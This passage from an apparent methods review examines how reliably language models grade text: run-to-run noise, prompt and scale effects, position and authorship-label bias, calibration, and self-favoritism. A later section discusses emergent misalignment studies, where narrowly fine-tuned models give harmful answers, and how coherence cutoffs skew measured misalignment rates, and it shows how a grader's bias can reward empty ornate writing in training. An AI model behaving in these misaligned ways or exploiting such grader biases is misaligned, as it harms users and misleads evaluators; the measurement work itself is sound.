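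The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models more often flagged things that weren't errors, such as magic in a fairy tale or a character who was bluffing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when a character tried on several suits after promising not to try any suit more than once. A grader that makes this kind of mistake would take points off coherent stories too.

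People can also miss most of the contradictions in a text. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), two professional writers of online novels looked for 1,000 errors that a Qwen model had planted in 200 stories. They found 17%, while the paper's automated checker found 55%. The writers earned a dollar per story and finished in two days, so they may have hurried, but many teachers and editors also read quickly. A grader that lowered its score for every contradiction could disagree with such readers because it had caught contradictions they missed.

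## How scores move with the prompt, the scale and the repeat run

Most of the experiments so far used one prompt, one scale and at most a few runs. The same model can score the same passage differently when a researcher repeats the request, rewords it, changes the scale, swaps the order of two texts or names an author. Averaging repeat runs removes only some of this variation.

### Splitting a score into passage, prompt and run

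In an invented example, a grader scores two passages from 1 to 7, using a lenient prompt twice and a strict prompt twice.

| Passage | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt | Grader's average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5 | 5, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 2 |

The grader's eight scores average 4, and their variance (the average squared distance from 4) is 1.5. The passage averages, 5 and 3, are each one point from 4, so the passages contribute 1² = 1. The prompt averages, 4.5 and 3.5, are each half a point away and contribute 0.5² = 0.25. Each run is also half a point from the average of its pair, which adds another 0.25:

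$$1.5 = \underbrace{1.00}_{\text{passage}}+\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{prompt}}+\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{run}}$$

The grader's offset, +1, doesn't appear in this sum because it raises all eight scores equally. Only the comparison with people reveals it.

Now suppose someone averages k runs of each of n prompts. If the runs are independent and the prompts are a random sample of reasonable wordings, the expected squared difference from the people's score is:

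$$\text{error} = \text{offset}^2+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nk}$$

| Scores averaged for each passage | Offset part | Prompt part | Run part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 1 prompt, 25 runs | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.26 |
| 5 prompts, 5 runs each | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| The same, with the offset subtracted | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

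Averaging 25 runs divides the part of the variance that comes from repeat runs by 25 and leaves the rest unchanged. With the lenient prompt, passage A's average score will settle at about 5.5, and more runs won't bring it closer to the 4 that people gave it.

In 2026, Sunkavalli broke down the variance in real scores from twelve models, six of them Claude models and none from OpenAI. Each model scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

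| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Some models scoring higher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeat runs | 7.8% |

Repeat runs account for only about a fifth of the variance that doesn't come from the essays, so even unlimited runs of one model would leave most of that variance. This breakdown doesn't include a component for the prompt because every model used the same rubric.

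A stable score can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed only one run to reach a reproducibility of 0.80, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores, but its scores averaged 189 points below the human ones, the largest offset of the twelve.

### Repeat runs

How much a score varies between identical requests depends on the model and the task. *Rating Roulette* had three open models judge three times whether a summary was consistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When the same models chose the better of two conversations, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

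For news summaries, the DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated their coherence scores fairly reliably, but all three models had very low alphas for fluency. These low alphas may overstate the inconsistency, because alpha also falls when nearly all the scores are alike.

Turning off random sampling makes the runs agree but doesn't make them more accurate. On the consistency question, the majority verdict of three runs was right more often than a typical single run or a run without random sampling. The gain over a single run was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, in line with the modest benefit of averaging repeated clinical ratings.

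Sunkavalli's results more directly separate random variation between runs from a consistent tendency to score high or low. Across 11 models, the temperature setting of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance. Lowering it to 0 changed each model's average score by at most 9 points out of 1,000. A harsh grader will therefore score more consistently at a low temperature, but about as harshly.

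Noise in individual scores matters less in an average over many texts. *MÖVE* had GPT-4o mini repeat its scoring ten times on 200 items per task, and the 95% confidence intervals for the averages were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. The intervals were narrow enough to separate good models from poor ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking.

### Wording and rubrics

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much a model's grading improves with longer instructions, using 34 criteria from eight collections of texts with human ratings. One prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. Another named the criterion, such as coherence, without defining it. The fullest prompt defined the criterion and described what each score meant. The researchers averaged 20 replies per request, which removed most of the run-to-run noise.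 They also scored the texts by perplexity, without a prompt.

| Model | Perplexity | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not available | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not available | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated better with human ratings when the prompt named the criterion, but explaining the criterion added almost nothing. The fullest rubric helped most with unusual criteria, such as how surprising a story is, where a model can't infer what the raters meant.

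Perplexity agreed with people better than prompting did on several simple qualities of text. For fluency, its correlation with people's scores was 0.43, compared with 0.31 for every kind of prompt. Across all the criteria for how a text reads, the average was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting. One of those criteria, harmlessness, had a correlation of 1.00, which suggests very few examples, so I trust the fluency result more than the average. The comparison also doesn't show whether perplexity would beat GPT-4 Turbo, whose perplexities outsiders couldn't compute.

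Better prompt wording may still change the offset between model and human scores, which correlations don't measure. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B rate the coherence of short explanations by other models, then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair critic. Average scores for the explanations from Command A, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 fell by 0.39 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The scores also spread out more, which helps when nearly everything gets a 5. But without human ratings, we can't tell which prompt produced scores closer to those readers would have given.

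Rewording a rubric can change which models look harsh. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the order of the models from most to least severe barely changed for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.89) but changed more for the English one (0.56). *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that even three wordings give an imprecise estimate of the prompt's effect.

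### Examples, and differences between tasks

Scored examples seem to help when a model misapplies the scale or fails to detect the fault in a text. Two scored essays greatly improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with teachers, and an example of an empty statement corrected GPT-4's profundity ratings in the ten-prompt experiment. But Bavaresco and colleagues found no systematic improvement from examples, paraphrased prompts or step-by-step reasoning on JUDGE-BENCH, their set of 20 datasets with human judgments.

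The task made far more difference. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people averaged 0.78 for the qualities of recipes and 0.22 for the qualities of replies in Persona Chat conversations. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain this gap, since the human ceilings were similar, at 0.65 and 0.61. GPT-4o's kappa for judging whether English sentences were acceptable was 0.34, well below the 0.55 of the open model Mixtral 8x7B. No model was best at everything, and the two Mixtral models did best on coherence. The ranking is out of date, since all 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and it includes no Claude model. But good agreement on one kind of text is probably still weak evidence of good agreement on another.

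### The scale

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the scale in January 2026. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o but no Claude model, scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students and models could use fractions, so the longer scales didn't allow finer distinctions. The table shows the models' absolute agreement with the students' average, measured by the intraclass correlation.

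| Scale | Average of six models | GPT-4o alone | News summaries, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and the 0–10 scale worst, but the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to matter much. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–10 for answers to open-ended questions and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences were. Each task had only 25 items, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

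The weak result on the 0–10 scale may be partly due to these particular twelve student raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the women hardly changed. The models' agreement with the men also fell by 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the women. The models agreed with one another slightly better on the 0–10 scale than on the other two.

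Still, when the team retested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures, in all eight comparisons the scores on the 0–5 scale agreed better with human scores than those on the 0–10 scale did.

Converting scores from one scale to another is risky too. After conversion to a common range, Gemini's scores for the news summaries agreed at 0.90 across the three scales, but those of the small Mistral 7B agreed at only 0.60. If someone halves a score out of 10 to compare it with a score out of 5, any difference may come from the scale rather than the text.

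### The order of two texts

Some graders choose the better of two texts instead of scoring each one. Swapping the texts and asking again checks whether their order affects the choice. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (a different Li from the scale study), did this with six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model compared every pair among 100 texts of five kinds, two of them meaningless, with one made of invented words and the other of real words in random order.

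| Texts compared | GPT-4.1 mini: same position chosen both times | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: same position chosen both times |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 51% | 87% |
| Random real words | 51% | 70% |
| Advertising slogans | 28% | 24% |
| Short poems | 39% | 14% |
| Scientific abstracts | 32% | 21% |

If a model chose the same position both times, its preferred text changed with the order. Claude was more consistent than GPT on all three kinds of meaningful text. On the meaningless paragraphs, Claude's choice depended mostly on position. Qwen 2.5 chose the same position for nearly every pair.

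Li also estimated how often each model picked the wrong text, without knowing the right answers. If each comparison is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the two orders will contradict each other with probability:

$$P(\text{contradiction})=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

Li fitted the error rate ε to the ranking that the comparisons produced, since more errors move the ranking further from a clean order. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the estimate was 13%, which by the formula should produce contradictions in about 23% of pairs. The actual figure was 39%, so the errors evidently weren't independent. Many may have involved poems of similar quality, where a mistake barely changes the ranking. The contradiction rate is therefore more direct evidence, and the error rates are best used for rough comparisons.

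Li considers an error rate near 50% desirable for meaningless text, because neither paragraph should be preferred. Claude's estimated error rates were 42% for invented words and 33% for random real words. GPT-4.1 mini's were 27% and 21%, low enough to suggest that it systematically preferred some meaningless paragraphs to others.

Li's separate estimates for each order look similar, but they may understate position bias because the search capped both error rates at 50%. A model that always picks the first text has an error rate of 0% when the better text comes first and 100% when it comes second, so the method couldn't represent Qwen's behavior.

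The prompt's wording also changes how much order matters. Removing the opening instructions about the grader's expertise raised GPT-4.1 mini's contradictions on slogans from 28% to 64%, while Claude's stayed at about 23%. Repeating the comparison in one order won't reveal these contradictions. GPT-4.1 mini's contradiction rate on the poems barely changed over three full rounds (39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%). Running both orders and counting contradictions as ties helps, and a tie is the right result for two meaningless paragraphs.

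### Who supposedly wrote it

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, changed only the name attached to a text. In their Queneau experiment, run between April and June 2025, the 556 people and 13 models chose whether the original passage (in English translation) or GPT-4's version better matched a given style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

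| Chose GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People and models both favored text labeled as human-written, but the effect was far stronger in the models, and it was larger in all 13 of them than in people. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar effect, so Queneau's fame can't be the main cause. The effect also persisted at temperature 0.

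One exercise required a text without the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. The models chose this version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. People's choices shifted the other way, from 39% to 18%. Each percentage is based on only 30 to 40 judgments, but the results suggest that a label can make a model more likely to choose a text despite a plain error.

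A second experiment paired 14 models as writers and graders and collected their explanations. Haverals and Martin looked for cases in which a model used the same criterion to favor one passage under correct labels and the other under swapped labels. This happened in 30% of the eligible cases for rule-following but only 9% for clarity and coherence. Coherence scores may therefore be less sensitive to labels than judgments of style. Labels can still affect them, though. Claude Sonnet 4 called the translator's Cockney dialect "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not reflect what drove the choice. Unless authorship matters to the task, the easiest remedy is to remove names and labels before grading.

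### Several prompts and several models

Averaging over prompts or models reduces parts of the error that averaging over repeat runs can't. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the calculation with simulated scores for 120 short requests written by learners of English. The simulation included four prompts, three models and five runs. For any one prompt and model, the five runs agreed closely (alphas of 0.91 to 0.94). Reliability was much lower when other prompts and models counted as equally valid ways to get a score.

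| Prompts × models × runs | Requests per text | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Four requests spread over two prompts and two models do better than five repeats of one prompt on one model. By the same formula, even unlimited repeats would reach only 0.80 for ranking. Kishore chose the variances, so the exact figures won't apply to real graders, but Sunkavalli's measurements also show more variance between models than between runs. The prompts all need to express the same rubric, because a wording that adds a criterion changes what the scores measure.

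Real comparisons that include GPT and Claude also support using several models. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), graders came from the Qwen, Llama, GPT, Gemini and Claude families. In the default setup, differences in how high or low each grader tends to score accounted for more than 94% of the variance in average scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Adding more texts doesn't reduce this kind of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a grader favors one system's writing, only adding more graders can average the preference away.

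Averaging scores can't remove a bias that all the models share. Kishore simulated such a bias by having every model reward length more than people did. The average over four prompts and three models still correlated with human scores at 0.88 and had almost no offset from them. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the errors with text length. The models gave an extra 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length.

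### Calibration on human scores

Finding an offset or a shared bias requires human scores for some of the texts. Sunkavalli tested how many are needed by using a small sample of the Portuguese essays to correct each model's average, then checking the result on other essays. The typical error (the root mean squared error) fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, but only to 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Correcting the spread of the model's scores as well lowered the error to 154. The remaining error came largely from disagreement about individual essays, which shifting the scale can't fix.

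Calibration made a bigger difference to pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration and 10% after. But wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

A sample used to correct the models' scores needs to include bad writing. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of these essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Sunkavalli warns that errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern. Still, a correction based mostly on good essays would raise every score, including any weak essay's score that was already too high.

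Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a more flexible correction. They assume that a grader's underlying score for a text depends on the human one and on features that the grader weighs differently:

$$Z_{\text{grader}}=\beta Z_{\text{people}}+\gamma_1X_1+\gamma_2X_2+\cdots$$

Each X is a feature, such as length, and its γ measures how much extra credit the grader gives for it. Once β and the γs have been estimated from a sample of human ratings, the equation can be solved to estimate the ratings people would have given. The method brought six models' scores closer to human ratings on two benchmarks. It could in principle correct a bias toward length or ornate vocabulary, but only if the equation includes that feature.

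A correction made for one model version also doesn't carry over to the next. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so the older model's correction would leave most of the newer one's offset in place. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a drop of 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

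## Chat models grading machine-written text, including their own

Safety researchers often change a model's training or its activations and then count how many of its answers are harmful. Either change can also damage the model's writing, so they have a grader score each answer for coherence and discard those that score too low.

### Coherence cutoffs

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually test for this by asking the model a few open-ended questions many times. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and separately for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

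According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the second condition is necessary because a grader may score incoherent text as harmful when it doesn't refuse to endorse harm.

The cutoff creates another problem because it changes how many answers are counted. In an invented example, researchers push a model's activations towards harmful behavior, first moderately and then strongly, and collect 100 answers at each strength.

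| | Moderate push | Strong push |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 90 | 20 |
| Coherent and harmful answers | 27 | 12 |
| Incoherent answers graded as harmful | 5 | 40 |
| Misalignment rate with no cutoff | 32% | 52% |
| Rate with a cutoff, out of all answers | 27% | 12% |
| Rate with a cutoff, out of coherent answers | 30% | 60% |

The strong push makes the model look more harmful by two of these rates and less harmful by the other. The same problem arose in the persona study, which added a harmful direction to a model's activations. Misalignment rose with the strength of the added direction until the writing became incoherent. The misalignment rate, calculated as a share of all answers, then fell only because so few coherent answers were left.

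Other studies calculate the misalignment rate from coherent answers only. *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, trained a model on harmless aesthetic preferences and collected 1,200 answers. GPT-4o mini classified 918 as coherent and 54 of those as misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers, but it would be 4.5% of all 1,200. If a tenth of the 282 answers discarded as incoherent were actually coherent and misaligned, the rate among coherent answers would be 8.7%.

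In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o scored the coherence of answers from four models before and after extra training on secure or insecure code. The number of discarded answers varied greatly between models.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
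| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Qwen3's average scores are close to the usual cutoff of 50, but its individual answers probably scored far from it. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 45 points after training on secure code, which is near the maximum possible on this scale. Roughly half of the answers must therefore have scored close to 100 and the rest close to 0. Any cutoff from 30 to 70 would remove nearly the same answers, about half of the data.

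*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found that coherence fell in all eight open models it tested. The share of coherent answers dropped by 27 percentage points for Qwen3 8B. According to the paper, the answers left after such a drop may be a skewed sample.

A large effect can survive any reasonable coherence cutoff. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful examples into prompts, either as demonstrations to imitate or as documents. When the examples were bad financial advice and no coherence filter was applied, the demonstrations produced unsafe answers 40.6% of the time and the documents never did. The demonstrations still produced more unsafe answers at cutoffs of 0, 30, 50 and 70. A cutoff can much more easily create or erase a difference of a percentage point or two, like the gap between 5.9% and 4.5%.

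### One cutoff, several definitions

A cutoff of 50 also means different things under different prompts. The prompt in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes a coherent answer as clear, relevant and well structured. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cutoff, but its prompt reserves the top score for answers free of hallucinations (made-up facts). A well-organized but false answer could score 100 under the first prompt and less under the second.

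In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) edited the activations of three small Qwen and Llama models to change traits such as flattery and hallucination. They noticed that their version of the hallucination prompt contradicted itself, because it also included an instruction not to judge whether an answer was correct. If an edit made a model invent more facts, the coherence score could fall even though the answers were still coherent.

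They therefore wrote a new prompt that separated coherence from factual accuracy, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescore 960 saved answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored. The main conclusion held, because the component they were testing made no clear difference to coherence under either prompt. They changed the grader and the prompt together, so the comparison can't show how much the contradiction had affected the scores. No people rated the answers.

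A difference would also have been hard to detect in the new scores, because 872 of the 960 answers got 100, including every answer in seven of the twelve comparisons. A stricter cutoff wouldn't separate these answers either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raised its cutoff from 50 to 99 in some experiments to keep only clearly coherent answers, but that cutoff would still keep 91% of the answers that DeepSeek rescored.

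Even at temperature 0, DeepSeek sometimes gave identical texts different scores. The 960 answers included 195 pairs of identical answers to the same question. The scores differed in two of these pairs, by 10 points in one and 20 in the other.

### A check against human ratings

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's scores with people's. The researchers used prompts, extra training and edited activations to make small open models write about a chosen concept. OLMo2 32B scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on several qualities, and the researchers scored about 1,200 of the texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. OLMo2 32B is an open model, so the results don't carry over to GPT or Claude.

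| Quality | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

This version of kappa penalizes a two-point disagreement twice as much as a one-point disagreement. The researchers all scored 30 other texts, and their kappa with one another averaged 0.82 across the qualities. The grader's kappa on fluency was lower than that, but it rarely confused the best texts with the worst, which matters most for filtering out broken writing.

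Nearly half of the disagreements over instruction following came from 176 texts that the researchers scored 1 (a weak response) and OLMo scored 2 (a full one). Many of these texts only elaborated on the instruction. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" might define the word "belief". This disagreement is about what the instruction asked for, so an extra line in the rubric might resolve much of it.

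The study also found that perplexity, a filter that takes less computation, can fall as the writing gets worse, because editing a model's activations often made it repeat itself and repeated words are easy to predict. The type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words, followed the fluency scores more closely. "The garden is green is green is green" has four different words out of eight, for a ratio of 0.5. The ratio only detects repetition, so a scrambled sentence with no repeated words would score a perfect 1.

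### Panels that look for weak summaries

A filter is only useful if it catches most of the bad texts. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (2025), tested how well language models do this on the SummEval news summaries. They counted a summary as unacceptable on a quality if experts had rated it 3 or lower out of 5. By that standard, 41% of the summaries were unacceptable on coherence.

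When GPT-4 flagged a summary as incoherent, the experts agreed 79% of the time (its precision), but it caught only 48% of the summaries they considered incoherent (its recall). Crowd workers did much worse, with a precision of 46% and a recall of 22%. The F1 score combines the two figures:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For finding incoherent summaries, this gives GPT-4 a score of 0.60 and the crowd workers 0.30.

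If these rates hold for all 1,600 summaries, GPT-4 would flag about 400 and pass 1,200, of which about 340 would still be incoherent. Discarding the flagged quarter would therefore reduce the share of incoherent summaries modestly, from 41% to 28%.

Combining strong models helped a little. The table averages the F1 scores for acceptable and unacceptable summaries.

| Grader | Coherence |
|---|---|
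| Crowd workers | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet (version not given) | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 |
| Average of the three models' scores | 0.76 |

A panel of three weaker models (GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Prometheus, a model trained for grading) scored 0.63, below the 0.70 its best member scored alone. Adding a grader helps only if it is reasonably accurate and makes different mistakes from the others. The strong models tended to make different mistakes. GPT-4 was harsh on very short summaries, Llama 3 70B often judged long ones irrelevant, and Claude marked summaries down for consistency because they lacked a central theme.

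The models' explanations also support the suspicion that lowercase text lowered the fluency scores in the later SummEval study. In 11% of the coherence cases the researchers reviewed, a model, usually GPT-4, objected to things like capitalization, while the experts judged the summary by how its sentences flowed. Models also gave lower coherence scores to summaries that contradicted the news article, which neither the experts nor the crowd workers did.

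### Fifty-nine perfect scores out of sixty

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score sentences written by models from five other companies. Those models read interviews with mathematics teachers and wrote one sentence about what each speaker was trying to express. In a sample of 60 sentences that people also rated, Claude gave 59 the maximum for coherence, so its coherence scores were almost no use.

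The table shows average coherence scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The human averages come from 12 sentences per model and Claude's from all 712.

| Writer | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.06 | 4.88 |
| Command R+ | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.78 | 5.00 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.86 | 4.99 |

People also gave most of the sentences high marks, so Claude's scores were on average only 0.44 points higher than theirs. But Claude missed the 0.6-point difference that people found between Command R+'s and GPT-5.1's sentences. Gemini's sentences often broke off in the middle, but Claude gave them only a slightly lower average score.

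In its explanations, Claude generally called a sentence logically cohesive if it contained no contradiction or obvious error in reasoning. It was apparently using the scale as a yes-or-no check, which could help remove gibberish but can't rank the sentences that pass. The people didn't agree very closely with each other either. The reliability of a single person's coherence rating was 0.49, and the reliability of the average of three people's ratings was 0.74.

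### Essays that GPT-4.1 wrote and marked

None of Claude's 59 perfect scores went to its own writing. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for an Estonian school-leaving exam and marked them in separate requests. It gave 19 of them the maximum of 27 points and took one point off the other for spelling errors.

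These marks look extraordinary compared with those the students received. Two human graders marked 764 trial essays from the same year group and gave about 14 points on average. One grader gave full marks seven times and the other twice, never to the same essay.

People never marked the 20 essays GPT-4.1 wrote, so we don't know what marks they deserved or whether GPT-4.1 favors its own writing. The prompt for writing them included the marking criteria, reworded as advice, and a model that followed this advice closely could earn a very high mark from a fair grader. The students were also sitting a trial exam, and some may not have tried hard.

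GPT-4.1 was generous to the students too. With a prompt that warned it against leniency, it gave their essays an average of 18.2 points, about 4.3 more than people did. The warning barely helped, since the gap without it was 4.7 points. General leniency would therefore explain part of the high marks for GPT-4.1's own essays. The rest is hard to explain because scores were capped at 27 points, so an essay that deserved 23 and one that deserved 27 could both get 27.

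Karjus and colleagues present this as a small experiment on how well a model can write the exam, and don't claim to have measured favoritism. To measure it, they would need human marks for the 20 essays and GPT-4.1's marks for equally good essays by people and other models.

### How to test for favoritism

A fair test has to separate a model's favoritism toward its own writing from general leniency and from real differences in quality. One way to do this is to have two models grade each other's writing as well as their own. In this invented example, GPT and Claude each grade the same two sets of texts.

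| Scores from | GPT's texts | Claude's texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| People | 4.0 | 3.9 |

GPT scores its own texts 0.4 points above Claude's, but they might be better. Claude, however, scores the two sets equally. Subtracting one gap from the other removes both the quality of the texts and each grader's general leniency:

$$(4.4-4.0)-(3.9-3.9)=0.4$$

The graders' preferences differ by 0.4 points in the direction of their own writing, but human scores are needed to tell how much each grader contributes to that gap. People prefer GPT's texts by 0.1 points. Compared with people, GPT favors its own texts by an extra 0.3 points and Claude favors its own by 0.1. GPT may be rewarding a style it also writes in, without recognizing the texts as its own.

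The test should also remove names, because the labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment swayed models even more than people.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) includes scores from people and from GPT-5, but does not use Claude as a grader. In the study, 162 people worked with GPT or Claude models to reproduce an image, write to an employer and turn sets of letters into funny phrases. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three people per task rated a sample without knowing which model had helped.

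| Work made with | GPT-5's average | People's average | Offset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 | 0.18 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 scored work from its own model family more generously, but the difference between the offsets was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). No Claude model graded the same work, so the study can't rule out that any grader would overrate the work from GPT models. Only a third of the people in the GPT group had used GPT-5, and the others had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An OpenAI image model generated the pictures for both groups.

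GPT-5 also agreed more closely with people on how to rank the work made with Claude. The published p-values imply that each family's correlation was based on about 27 people's work. A standard calculation shows that a difference this large between two such correlations would arise by chance about 23% of the time. These results are consistent with no favoritism, mild favoritism or a somewhat larger bias.

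Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.30 in both cases. But they compared GPT-5 with the average of three people, and the people only with one another. If two people correlate at r, another person should correlate with a three-person average at about:

$$\frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\sqrt{1+2r}}$$

| Task | Two people | One person and a three-person average (predicted) | GPT-5 and the three-person average |
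|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

By this estimate, GPT-5 did slightly better than another person would on the images and about half as well on the two writing tasks.

The rubric for the funny phrases also shows how a combined score can reduce the penalty for incoherence. One person submitted lists of words, including "Boat Lamp Milk Pen Flower", and GPT-5 still gave the set an average of 2.83. Coherence was only one of four criteria, and another gave marks for being inoffensive, which a list of everyday objects easily earns.

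### Scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a grader's scores to train a model, in which case different grading errors matter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the grader's score r for an answer is its true quality q, plus a constant offset c, plus a bonus γ for some feature x, such as ornate vocabulary. A common training method compares each score with the average for the same prompt:

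$$r_i-\bar r=(q_i-\bar q)+\gamma\,(x_i-\bar x)$$

The offset cancels out because it shifts every score by the same amount. A grader that is two points too harsh would make a pass mark unreliable but would make no difference here. The bonus remains even after calibration that only shifts the scores up or down.

For example, a model writes a clear paragraph worth 4 points and an ornate, empty one worth 2. If the grader adds 2.5 points for ornate language, the scores are 4 and 4.5, and training on them makes the model more likely to produce the empty paragraph. With a bonus below 2 points, the grader would still have ranked the two correctly. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but the bonus always favors ornate text. GPT-5's tendency to score literary nonsense highly could have this effect if a developer used the model as a grader.

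A saturated scale causes the opposite problem. If a grader gives every answer to a prompt the maximum score for coherence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly did with the interview sentences, no score differs from the average, so training on those scores would teach the model nothing about coherence.

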